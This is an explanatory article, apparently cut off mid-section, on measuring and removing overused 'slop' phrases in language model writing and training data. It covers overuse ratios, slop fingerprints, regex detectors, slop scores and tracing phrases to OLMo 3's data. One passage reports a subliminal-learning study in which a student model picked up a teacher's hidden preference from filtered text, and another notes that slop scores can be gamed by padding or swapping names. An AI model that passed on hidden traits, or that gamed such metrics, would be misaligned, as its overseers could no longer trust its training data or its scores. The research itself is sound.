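# Detecting and suppressing overused "slop" phrases in language model output and training data

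## What slop phrases are and what suppressing them is meant to achieve

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, repeat certain words, names and sentence patterns far more often than people do. Many readers call these habits "slop". In fiction, the best-known example is a character named Elara, whom Paech, Roush and colleagues associate in *Antislop* (2025) with another phrase that models overuse, "voice barely above a whisper". In essays and business writing, it is the pattern "It's not X, it's Y". Many people also now treat the em dash as proof that a machine wrote the text. In May 2026, social media users accused Nike of using AI because a post about a tennis player contained one, according to FIU News' *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (2026).

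Slop phrases are a problem because of how often models use them, not because any of them is a mistake in itself. "It's not X, it's Y" is a version of epanorthosis, a self-correcting figure from classical rhetoric. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, reports early signs that models overuse it in some genres and underuse it in others. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by giving four models bare requests such as "Write a story". The name Elara appeared in 13.1% of the stories, but its frequency in a collection of 2,700 contemporary English novels rounds to zero per million words.

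A slop phrase is a word, name, phrase or sentence pattern that a model uses far more often than human writers do in the same kind of text. That human writing is called the human baseline, and the overuse ratio is the model's frequency divided by the baseline's. Paech and colleagues found character names, sensory clichés (the whisper), intensifiers ("a profound sense") and fixed sentence constructions among the overused patterns. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) studied names in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* because names are an extreme case and easy to count.

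Whether a phrase counts as slop depends on the kind of human text it is compared with. Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026), in *SlopBench*, compared the output of eighteen models with emails, blog posts, tweets and workplace chat that people wrote before ChatGPT existed. The people almost never used an em dash, while the models averaged between 1.5 and 16.5 per thousand words. But these genres are a poor guide to punctuation in general. Druck (2026), in *AI Tells*, a study from the marketing firm Graphite, used 10,000 human-written articles as the baseline and found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the em dash 88% less often than the human writers, while Claude Opus 5 used it about as often. The em dash is therefore a slop phrase only for some models in some genres. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint*, makes the same point about individuals, arguing that a dash is no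 evidence of AI use when the writer has always used dashes.

Words can also keep their reputation as slop after models stop overusing them. The typical model in Roongta and colleagues' test now uses "delve" and "tapestry", two of the most mocked AI words, no more often than people do.

"Slop" also has a wider meaning. The Oxford definition covers AI-generated material that people often view as "low-quality or inaccurate". In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people from writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology what makes a text slop. Repetition was only one of many answers, which also included padding, irrelevance, factual errors and bias. Three professional copy editors then judged whole texts as slop or not, and they agreed about as much as they would have by chance. Counting phrases measures slop only in the narrow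 sense, not whether a text is accurate or useful, but two people who count the same phrases in the same texts will get the same number.

### Tics, dispositions and markers

A tic is a model's visible habit of producing a particular slop phrase. For example, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors where the word was unnecessary.

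A disposition is a lasting tendency in what a model does or prefers, and it may show in many ways besides one phrase. When OpenAI investigated the overuse of "goblin", it also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. That looks like a general leaning toward whimsical creatures, of which "goblin" was the most noticeable sign. Deleting every "goblin" would leave the other creatures in place. Other dispositions are unrelated to style, such as a preference for one animal over another or a willingness to deceive.

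A marker is a feature of text from which someone can infer a disposition or which model the text came from. Tics often serve as markers, but a marker can be something no reader would notice. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied student models, which learn from text generated by a teacher model. They replaced each word in the models' answers with its part of speech and compared sequences of three to five of these tags. Using only these sequences, they picked DeepSeek-R1 from a pool of candidates as the original teacher of twelve publicly released models, even though other groups had since trained those models further.

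### How a model picks the next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a piece of text, such as a whole word or a fragment. For example, "catatonic" might consist of the tokens "cat" and "atonic". Mustafa Ocal, a computing researcher interviewed by FIU News, compares the process to a phone keyboard, which suggests "gym", "store" and "hospital" after someone types "Tomorrow I will go to the". A language model does something similar on a much larger scale and also takes the preceding text into account.

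At each step the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, then

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again.

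As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a story begins "Once upon a time, Princess" and only three names can follow: Elara with a logit of 5, Nadia with 3 and Freya with 2. The formula gives Elara a probability of about 84%, Nadia 11% and Freya 4%. Sampling a thousand stories would therefore produce about 840 Elaras. This is why a tic that is hard to see in a single answer is obvious in a large collection.

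If we now lower Elara's logit from 5 to 2 and leave the others alone, Elara's probability falls to 21% and Nadia's rises to 58%. Most of the probability that Elara loses goes to whichever name was already the runner-up. Most suppression methods work by lowering the score of an unwanted token, so anyone using them has to consider what will replace it.

### How training sets the scores

The logits depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training begins with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. The pre-trained model can continue a document but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually with some mix of three methods.

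In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to predict them token by token. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains directly on these pairs, while older methods first train a separate reward model to score responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program or another model gives each a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded behavior more common. If answers containing a stock phrase happen to get higher rewards, training makes the phrase more common along with everything else in those answers.

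Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its model OLMo 3, and Hamilton and Mimno put the pre-training set at about 3.89 billion documents. In the post-training data they found 78,958 stories: 68,674 in the SFT data, 6,876 in the DPO data and 3,408 in the RL data. A few thousand documents at this stage may affect how a model tells a story more than millions of web pages do, so post-training is an obvious place to look for the source of an overused phrase.

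Changing all of a model's weights is expensive, so researchers often train a LoRA adapter (the name stands for low-rank adaptation). They freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W₀ the new matrix is

W = W₀ + (α/*r*)BA,

where B and A are two thin matrices, the rank *r* sets how thin they are, and α sets how strongly the addition counts. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, and an adapter of rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Since W₀ never changes, anyone who holds the adapter can turn it up, turn it down or take it off. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, even switched adapters on and off at single tokens to see where in the text a learned behavior took effect.

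### How one model's text reaches the next

A verbal tic in one model can spread to others because developers often train models on other models' output. The most direct way is to use that output as example answers. Jang and colleagues note that OLMo 2's developers used responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o in fine-tuning. Preference pairs are another route. Models commonly write both the preferred and the rejected response, so training favors machine-written text whichever response is chosen.

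Synthetic stories also enter training data, sometimes without anyone setting out to collect fiction. About three-quarters of the stories in OLMo 3's post-training data come from sources built on WildChat, a collection of logged conversations between people and ChatGPT. Web scraping also adds generated text that no developer chose. Druck cites an estimate by Graphite that AI now generates half of the articles being published online.

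Training can also reinforce a model's verbal tic in later models of the same line. OpenAI describes a process in which training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. Those answers become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training makes goblins even more likely. The company found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

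### Three aims

People who set out to remove slop phrases may want any of three things, and they often don't say which.

The most modest aim of suppression is better prose. Someone wants a story or an email without the stock phrases, and they can judge the result by reading it. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether the model would have written "Elara" without suppression.

A more demanding aim is a model that no longer favors the phrase even when nothing is suppressing it. Paech and colleagues' Antislop Sampler improves the prose without achieving this. It checks the text as the model writes, deletes any banned phrase that appears and has the model generate again from that point. In their tests it removed every phrase on the banlist (the list of things to suppress) and slightly improved the writing, as judged by another model, but it left the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI's remedy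 for GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, also left the weights unchanged. The company added an instruction against mentioning goblins and published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

The third aim is for a new model to learn from an old model's text without picking up anything else the old one would pass on. This can fail even when the text looks clean. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They used a second model to discard paraphrases that strayed from the original meaning, and a keyword filter to remove any that hinted at the animal. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. When asked about its favorite animal, the fine-tuned copy named the dolphin 19 percentage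 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases from a model that hadn't been told it loved dolphins.

That filter was enough to produce clean sentences, but the student still picked up the teacher's preference. This is an instance of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that never mentions the trait. The experiment is limited evidence because the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, the teacher and student were the same small model, and the filter didn't target slop phrases. It doesn't establish that a model trained on stories without the name "Elara" inherits anything worrying, but it does mean that clean-looking training text is weak evidence that a student has no unwanted traits.

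### The order of the work

Suppression has to start with measurement, because the best-known tics are a poor guide to what a model actually overuses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 uses em dashes 99% less often than its predecessor, but 2,548 words, phrases and patterns still appear in its articles at least twice as often as in comparable human ones (Franzen, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*). A list made for one model also goes out of date quickly. Only 45% of the overused patterns that Druck found in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were common to both models.

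The next step is to trace the phrase to its source, if the training data or rewards can be inspected. A developer who knows the source can remove it. OpenAI found the cause of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5, whose training had already started, so it had to fall back on an instruction. Anyone who doesn't know the source has to suppress the phrase, either while the model writes or by training the model again.

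After the phrases are suppressed, someone has to check the result, and searching for the banned phrases is not enough. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that when they banned the names a model used most, other names replaced them, an effect known as displacement. Catching displacement requires a new count of everything the model overuses, including phrases that weren't on any list. If the cleaned text will be used to train another model, the check must also cover that model's behavior on questions unrelated to the banned phrases.

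## Measuring a model's overused phrases

To find the phrases a model overuses, researchers count the words and phrases in a large sample of its writing and compare the counts with those from human writing. Paech and colleagues automated this as the first stage of Antislop, which they presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. They worked with fiction, but the same steps apply to emails or news articles if the prompts and human baseline match the genre.

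### Building a slop fingerprint

The procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model for 2,000 stories of about 1,000 words each, using writing prompts from Reddit.
2. Count every word, every bigram (two words in a row) and every trigram (three in a row). Remove very common words such as "the", "above" and "against" before counting bigrams and trigrams, so that "her heart hammered against her ribs" yields "heart hammered ribs".
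3. Divide the frequency of each pattern *p* in the model's stories by its frequency in human writing. This gives the overuse ratio, ρ(*p*) = f_LLM(*p*) / f_human(*p*).
4. Drop any pattern that doesn't appear under at least three different prompts. Otherwise, one story that repeats its hero's name forty times could put that name on the list.
5. Rank the remaining patterns by their ratios and keep the top 120 words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams. These 200 entries are the model's slop fingerprint.

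Step 3 uses two human baselines. For single words, Paech and colleagues took frequencies from wordfreq, a software library that covers many kinds of text. For bigrams and trigrams, they built their own baseline from creative writing on Reddit and public-domain books from Project Gutenberg.

Some of the ratios reported for gemma-3-12b, a small model from Google, are very large. The name "Elara" appeared in its stories 85,513 times as often as in the human baseline. The ratio was 3,833 for "unsettlingly" and 2,882 for "shimmered". Trigrams had lower ratios, such as 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" and 550 for "felt profound sense".

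Many of the same patterns recur across models. "Flickered" was among the top 120 words for 66 of 67 models (98.5%). "Voice barely whisper", which is what remains of "voice barely above a whisper" after step 2, was among the top 40 trigrams for 46 of them (68.7%).

### When the ratio misleads

A ratio of 85,513 doesn't mean that gemma-3-12b puts an Elara on every page. The ratio is so high mainly because human writers almost never use the name. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which a model has written 2 million words of fiction and the human baseline contains 100 million words:

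| Word | Count in model text | Model, per million words | Human, per million words | Overuse ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| whispered | 4,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 20 |
| moonward | 3 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 150 |

"Whispered" appears twice as often as "Elara" in these stories, but its ratio is 5,000 times smaller. "Moonward" ranks above "whispered" even though it appears only three times in the whole collection, too rarely for any reader to notice.

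The top figure is also fragile. A human frequency of 0.01 per million means that "Elara" occurred exactly once in the baseline. If it had occurred twice, the ratio would be 50,000 instead of 100,000, so the difference between those two ratios means very little. If it had never occurred, the formula would divide by zero and the ratio would be undefined.

Paech and colleagues deal with the zeros by keeping separate lists for patterns that never occur in the human baseline. In their 2,000-item banlist for gemma-3-12b, they reserved 480 places for such patterns (80 words, 200 bigrams and 200 trigrams) and filled the other 1,520 from the ranking by ratio. A simpler remedy is to add a small constant to both frequencies before dividing. If we add one occurrence per million words in the example above, Elara's ratio drops to about 991, "whispered" stays at about 20, and "moonward" falls to 2.5. The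 ranking now looks much closer to how noticeable each word would be to a reader.

Even when a phrase is common in the human text, the ratio of model to human frequency can mislead if that text is from the wrong genre. Suppose a model writing fiction uses "whispered" 2,000 times per million words, while humans use it 100 times per million in general text and 1,000 times per million in fiction. The model's rate is twenty times the general rate but only twice the fiction rate. Most of the apparent overuse in the first comparison comes from the difference in genre.

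Antislop's baseline for single words, wordfreq, covers far more than fiction, so it can exaggerate how much models overuse words that are common in stories. "Nodded", "muttered", "grinned" and "whispered" are each on the lists of more than two-thirds of the 67 models, surely in part because characters in stories nod and mutter more than people in news reports do. The trigram results are more trustworthy because their baseline consists largely of fiction.

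The prompts can also distort the list. "Containment" and "addendum" are among the top words for about three-quarters of the models, which is odd for general fiction. Both words are common on the SCP Foundation, a horror-fiction site whose stories imitate laboratory files. A few prompts in that style would be enough for both words to meet the three-prompt rule.

A baseline can also come from the wrong era. Most Project Gutenberg books are about a century old or older, so "smartphone" would have an enormous ratio in a model's stories, as it would in stories by living novelists. Very recent text lowers the ratios of overused phrases because some of it is machine-written. Suppose people use a phrase 10 times per million words and a model uses it 1,000 times, a true ratio of 100. If model output makes up a fifth of the supposedly human baseline, the baseline rate rises to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000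 = 208 per million, and the measured ratio falls to 4.8. This is a good reason to use text from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as Roongta and colleagues did, although such a baseline gets a little more dated every year.

### Comparing fingerprints across models

Comparing two fingerprints shows how similar two models' habits are. Paech and colleagues compared the rank of each entry on the two lists and averaged the differences. If "flickered" is first on one list and fourth on the other, it contributes a difference of three. They then ran hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly joins the closest models or groups until they all form one tree.

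Models from the same family had more similar lists of overused phrases than models from different families. Nearly every model overuses "flickered", but a list of 200 entries can include both phrases common to most models and phrases particular to one family. A banlist made for one family will therefore catch only some of another family's slop.

Paech and colleagues also placed several human authors on the tree. A version of gemma-3-12b that they had trained to avoid its slop phrases landed closer to those authors than any other model did. This is weaker evidence of human-like writing than it sounds, because the training targeted the same kind of phrases they used to compute the distance.

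Paech's *Slop Forensics Toolkit* builds the tree another way, using a method from biology. It treats each model as a species and each slop phrase as a genetic trait. A model gets a 1 if the phrase is on its list of most overused patterns and a 0 otherwise. PHYLIP, a program biologists use to compare DNA sequences, then looks for the tree that needs the fewest changes from branch to branch to produce all the ones and zeros.

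Some people hope to use these trees to learn where a model came from. The blog post *Using slop forensics to determine model ancestry* (2025) describes an earlier plan to use a flowchart of questions, such as how the model was developed and what it will say about topics that a state censors. Its author dropped the plan after discovering Paech's tool. Hundreds of slop phrases are harder to disguise than a model's account of itself, which a developer can easily change through training.

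A family tree is only a rough picture of how models are related. A developer can train one model on the output of several unrelated ones, which a tree that gives each model one parent can't show. Two models can also share phrases because their developers used the same public dataset. A close match between two models' phrases is a reason to look for a connection, but it doesn't establish which model learned from the other.

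### Finding sentence patterns

None of this counting works for "It's not X, it's Y", because X and Y are different every time. Researchers search for such constructions with regular expressions, which are formulas that describe a whole class of strings. A simple one for this family is

`\bnot (just|only|merely)\b[^.?!]{1,80}\bbut\b`

The regular expression matches the word "not", followed by "just", "only" or "merely", then between 1 and 80 characters that don't end a sentence, then the word "but". `\b` marks the edge of a word, so "knot" and "butter" don't match. The expression finds "not just a phone but a way of life" but misses "It's not a phone. It's a way of life", which needs a second expression.

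Paech and colleagues use five regular expressions, which together cover contractions such as "isn't", versions with a dash, versions that run over two sentences, and "no longer X. It's Y". The expressions also contain long lists of exceptions. For example, "I don't mind. It's still early" would match, but one exception excludes it because "still" comes after "it's". Some sentences that correct nothing still match, such as "She wasn't home. It was late".

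By this count, some models use the construction 6.3 times as often as people do. That ratio is much smaller than Elara's, but the construction is common in human writing, so a sixfold increase is easy to notice.

Such counts are less reliable the more often the expressions are wrong. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) tests a detector of the "not … but" frame in Italian on 206 short passages that two annotators labeled by hand. The detector's precision, the share of its hits that were real corrections, was 0.45, and its recall, the share of real corrections it found, was 0.52. The annotators agreed only modestly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

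The precision was also much higher on model output (0.82) than on human writing (0.17). Models tend to use the figure of speech in its textbook form, while people mostly write "not" and "but" to draw ordinary contrasts.

The overuse ratio can be far off when a detector's share of false hits differs between model and human text. Suppose the detector finds 100 hits in a model's text and 100 in the same amount of human text. The ratio appears to be 1, which would mean no overuse. But about 82 of the model's hits are real and only about 17 of the human ones are, so the true ratio is nearly 5.

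### The Epanorthosis Index

Boggia then used an English version of the detector to compare model and human writing in seven genres. Three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote short texts from neutral prompts that didn't mention any rhetorical figure. The human texts included Wikipedia articles, Conan Doyle's fiction, answers from Stack Exchange, and speeches by Lincoln and Jefferson. Boggia cut all the texts into passages of a few hundred words and counted the detector's hits per 10,000 words.

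The Epanorthosis Index is an overuse ratio for a single figure of speech. It is the model's rate divided by the human rate in the same genre, so an index of 1 means the model uses the figure as often as human writers do, and an index below 1 means the model uses it less often.

| Genre | Human rate | Model rate | Index | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedic | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.89 |
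| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Informal question-and-answer | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 0.03 |

In speeches, the models used the figure about twice as often as the human orators. The excess came from the larger models. Sonnet's rate was 37 and Opus's was 46, while Haiku's was 15, level with the humans. In informal answers, the models used the figure only a fifth as often as people did. Boggia concludes that models add it where it sounds impressive and leave it out where a person would casually correct themselves.

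Boggia proposes summarizing the mismatch as the average absolute value of log(index) over the genres. With the logarithm, a figure that is twice as common and one that is half as common count as equally large errors, and the absolute value keeps them from canceling out. The average for the seven genres in the table is about 0.65, so the models' rate is typically too high or too low by a factor of about 1.9.

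The evidence behind these numbers is weak. The *p*-values come from a permutation test, in which a program shuffles the labels "human" and "model" among the passages 5,000 times and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one. Researchers usually treat a *p*-value of 0.05 or less as significant. But Boggia ran seven tests, and if there were no real differences, seven independent tests would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one such result. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.007. The results for oratory and question-and-answer both miss that threshold, and Boggia calls them suggestive rather than confirmed.

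Another problem is that the human speeches, essays and stories are from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so the gap in oratory partly reflects the difference between modern English and the English of speakers such as Abraham Lincoln.

The detector's errors could change the results even more. If the English detector had the same precision as the Italian one, the index would rise from 2.2 to about 11 for oratory and from 0.2 to about 0.8 for question-and-answer, and most of the apparent underuse in question-and-answer would disappear. This calculation is rough because precision probably varies by language and genre, and it leaves out recall. Still, it suggests that the overuse in speeches is more likely to be real than the underuse in informal answers.

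### Slop scores

Fingerprints and indexes are awkward for comparing dozens of models, so some benchmarks give each model a single slop score. The best-known score is part of EQ-Bench, a group of benchmarks that Sam Paech maintains. According to Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, each model responds to 32 writing prompts three times, producing 96 pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet grades them against a rubric, then compares pieces by different models in pairs to produce a ranking. The slop score, shown in its own column beside the ranking, measures how often a model uses words and phrases that language models typically overuse. Another column covers repetition.

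Paech's toolkit computes this kind of score. It first profiles many models and merges the results into shared lists of overused words, bigrams, trigrams and longer phrases. It then gives each model a "slop index", a combined measure of how heavily the model uses the listed terms. The shared lists make models comparable, but they may miss a habit unique to one model, such as ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins. A habit missing from the lists doesn't affect the model's score.

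skills.sh's *Slop Score Analysis*, a small add-on for coding agents, applies a similar idea to any text file. It counts slop words and slop trigrams per thousand words and "not X but Y" constructions per thousand characters, and reports them along with an overall score. Human writing scores about 10 on its scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 20, GPT-4o in the upper 40s and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the upper 70s. All three models are now out of date, so these figures are useful for understanding the scale and not for choosing a model.

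The tool's documentation doesn't give the weights behind the overall score, so it is better to read the components than the total. The documentation's sample result is for a text of 2,116 words, and its rates work out to about seven slop words and four "not X but Y" constructions. The overall score is 6.26, lower (and so supposedly more human) than the human baseline of 10. That score doesn't show how often the "not X but Y" construction appears, though four uses in roughly eight pages could easily annoy a reader.

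A model could get an excellent slop score while writing badly. "Tom went to the store. The store was nice. He bought a nice thing and went home" contains no slop phrases. A model could also avoid being penalized for the name "Elara" by using "Elira" in every story instead. Padding would improve the score too. If a 1,000-word story contains ten slop words, adding 1,000 words of filler with no slop words cuts the rate from 10 per thousand to 5. Good writing can also score badly, as when an essay on medieval weaving uses the word "tapestry" many times.

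NC-Bench's *AI-isms* scores 118 models on avoiding typical AI phrasing and lists their overall creative writing scores alongside. The two rankings differ. ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite comes first for avoiding AI phrasing, with 93.4%, but gets only 82.4% for creative writing. A reasoning version of GPT-5.4 gets a slightly lower 91.6% for phrasing but 91.2% for creative writing. The AI-isms score is part of the creative writing score, so the two models must differ by even more on the other parts.

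EQ-Bench's ranking, which uses a language model as the judge, could in principle catch bad prose that contains no slop phrases. But the judge may give higher scores to phrasing that models overuse or to writing that resembles its own. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations and so has a commercial interest, also objects to grading by checklist. A dull poem can get full marks if the checklist only requires an eight-line poem about the moon. Surge AI would rather measure originality, emotional weight, rhythm, imagery and surprise, which are hard to turn into checklist items.

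### What editors mark as slop

Human judgment has its own problems as a measure, as Shaib and colleagues found when they asked professional copy editors to mark slop in news articles and in short answers to search queries. They gave the editors a guide with seven labels based on their survey of 19 experts. Density (too many words for the content) and relevance concern how useful the information is. Factual errors and bias concern its quality. Structure, coherence and tone concern style. Structure is the label closest to slop phrases because it covers repetition and formulaic sentences.

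Of the 19 experts, nine had mentioned relevance, seven factual errors and seven repetition. Only two had mentioned formulaic writing.

A phrase count would miss two of the passages that all the editors marked, because neither contains any overused words. One was a digression about surgeons who treated injured gladiators in the Roman Empire, which the editors considered irrelevant to the article. The other was a quotation about climate change that the article attributed to the wrong person.

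The researchers measured agreement in several ways, and the results differ a lot:

- **Which passages are bad.** Depending on the pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor marked overlapped with passages that the other had marked. This comparison ignores the labels.
- **Which texts are slop overall.** The near-chance agreement on this question corresponds to Cohen's kappas between −0.12 and 0.11. Kappa tends to be low when one answer is rare, and the editors called only 36% of the texts slop. But a statistic that is less sensitive to this, Gwet's AC1, still came out between 0.07 and 0.21.
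- **What is wrong with a text.** On the same AC1 scale, agreement was good for factual errors (0.75) and bias (0.73) and moderate for density (0.55) and coherence (0.51). It was poor for relevance and tone (both 0.24) and worst for structure (0.15).

Agreement was worst on the label that includes repetition, perhaps partly because the editors read one article at a time, which hides any tic that shows only across a large collection. Counting is better than reading for finding such tics.

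Still, the more passages the editors marked in a text, the more likely they were to call it slop (the correlation was 0.63). Overall, irrelevance was the best predictor of that verdict, followed by low density and poor tone. In the short answers, factual and structural problems mattered most, while in news articles the main predictors were irrelevance, padding, bias, incoherence and poor tone.

Shaib and colleagues then looked for an automatic substitute by training simple statistical models to predict the editors' verdicts from measurable features of the text. Grammatical features alone, such as how deeply clauses nest, worked best, ahead of vocabulary counts. But given a random slop text and a random clean text, the best model would rank the pair correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

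Language models did worse. Using the same guide as the editors, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled only 3% to 8% of the texts as slop, while the editors labeled about 35%. The models found at most 12% of the texts that the editors had labeled as slop, and their agreement with the editors was no better than chance.

GPT-5 was no better at locating the bad passages. When the researchers asked it about each of the seven problems separately, its highlights covered only about 3% of the text that the editors had highlighted, even though it marked something in 80% of the news articles and the editors did so in 82%. Qwen-7B, a much smaller model, found about 30% after the researchers trained it on the task, though the settings weren't identical. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may be better judges. Anyone who wants to use one should first test it against human readers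 on the same kind of text.

### Choosing a measure

The overuse ratio is the right starting point for building a banlist, as long as the model's text comes from the genre people will use the model for. A list built from stories is little help with business emails. It also helps to set a minimum frequency, which keeps out rare words such as "moonward", and to have a person read the list before banning anything.

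A phrase's plain frequency is a better guide than the ratio to what readers will notice. Paech and colleagues found that one version of Mistral Small used "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 writing prompts, an average of more than once per prompt. That much repetition would bother a reader whatever the ratio was.

A count of a sentence pattern should be reported with a hand check of perhaps a hundred hits from the model's text and a hundred from the human baseline. These samples give the detector's precision on each set of text, which readers can use to correct the model-to-human ratio. Without the check, a comparison of a model with human writers may be off by a factor of five. Comparing two versions of the same model is safer because the detector's errors are likely to be similar for both.

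A slop score is convenient for comparing many models on the same prompts or for following one model over time. It stops being reliable once developers train a model to avoid the phrases on the scorer's list, because the score will then improve even if other overused phrases have replaced them. A new fingerprint can detect the replacements, as can the Graphite counts for articles and a measure called the Slop Ratio for character names.

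Human readers have to judge whether the writing is good. The editors' results suggest asking them to mark specific passages and problems instead of giving a single verdict on the whole text. Blind comparisons, in which readers don't know which model wrote which version, are useful when the aim is only to learn whether suppression has made the prose better or worse.

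## Tracing phrases to training data and rewards, and removing them there

A slop fingerprint lists what a model overuses but doesn't show where the overuse came from. To find the source, researchers count a phrase at each stage of the training data and in the model's output, or compare the model before and after post-training. They can also check whether the training reward is higher for answers that contain the phrase.

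Most developers keep their training data and rewards private, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as OLMo 3 and Meta's Llama. The main exception is OpenAI's investigation into why its own models mentioned goblins so often.

### Looking for the lighthouse keeper in the training data

Hamilton and Mimno searched a model's whole training set for the source of one overused pattern. They collected 20,000 stories by sending five bare requests, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo 3 reasoning model. They used another model to extract the characters' names, settings and professions, then looked for a minimal set of the most common words.

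The final list has 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contain at least one of them. Three are names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven are professions (keeper, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor), and the last is "lighthouse", which appears in just over half of the stories. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The names vary more by model. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in OLMo's.

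The researchers then looked for these words in contemporary novels and in OLMo 3's training data, using a classifier to separate fiction from everything else. OLMo is the only one of the four models with public training data, so the fairest comparison is between that data and OLMo's own stories. All rates here are per million words:

| Word | Novels | OLMo pre-training fiction | OLMo post-training fiction | OLMo's own stories |
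|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Mara | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 | 85 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |
| keeper | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 | 714 |
| baker | 20 | 10.6 | 11.9 | 66 |

The names' frequency in the pre-training data can't by itself explain how often OLMo uses them. "Elara" is about 5,500 times as common in OLMo's writing as in the fiction in that data. It is still 61 times as common as in the post-training stories, and "lighthouse" is 194 times as common.

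The words are more common in the smaller datasets that OLMo's developers used late in training:

| Stage | Stories | Stories with any of the 11 words | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno put the total at 3,053 of 78,958 stories, slightly more than the sum of the three stages, which is 3,010. The share also varies by source, at 2.6% in the stories derived from WildChat, which make up most of the collection, and 20.4% in one set of 1,650 stories whose label suggests exercises in following several constraints at once.

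*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as having traced the recurring names to preference data. The counts support only the weaker claim that the words are more frequent in that data. Hamilton and Mimno didn't retrain a model without the 3,053 stories, so nobody knows whether removing them would stop OLMo from writing about lighthouses.

Their DPO count also covers only the accepted answer in each pair, while DPO learns from the difference between the accepted and rejected answers. If 8% of the rejected stories also contained one of the words, DPO would be unlikely to make those words more common, but it would be much more likely to do so if the figure were 2%. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it writes itself, so the stories in the dataset are weak evidence of what earned a reward.

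The overall share of 3.9% may also be misleading. Much of the post-training fiction is fan fiction about cartoons, video games and Japanese media, and those requests usually include the characters. Someone who types "Write a story" leaves the name and setting to the model. The stories with the 11 words are concentrated in generic fiction, so they could make up much more than 3.9% of the answers to open requests. That would make OLMo's behavior less mysterious than it appears from the table.

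Hamilton and Mimno offer a different guess. Many of the post-training stories contain copyrighted characters or adult content, and models may learn during alignment to avoid both. That could lead them to safe subjects such as a lonely lighthouse keeper. Hamilton and Mimno leave testing this to future work.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

A researcher who can't see the training data can still compare a base model, which has only been pre-trained, with the finished assistant. Tom Juzek and Zina Ward investigated "delve" this way.

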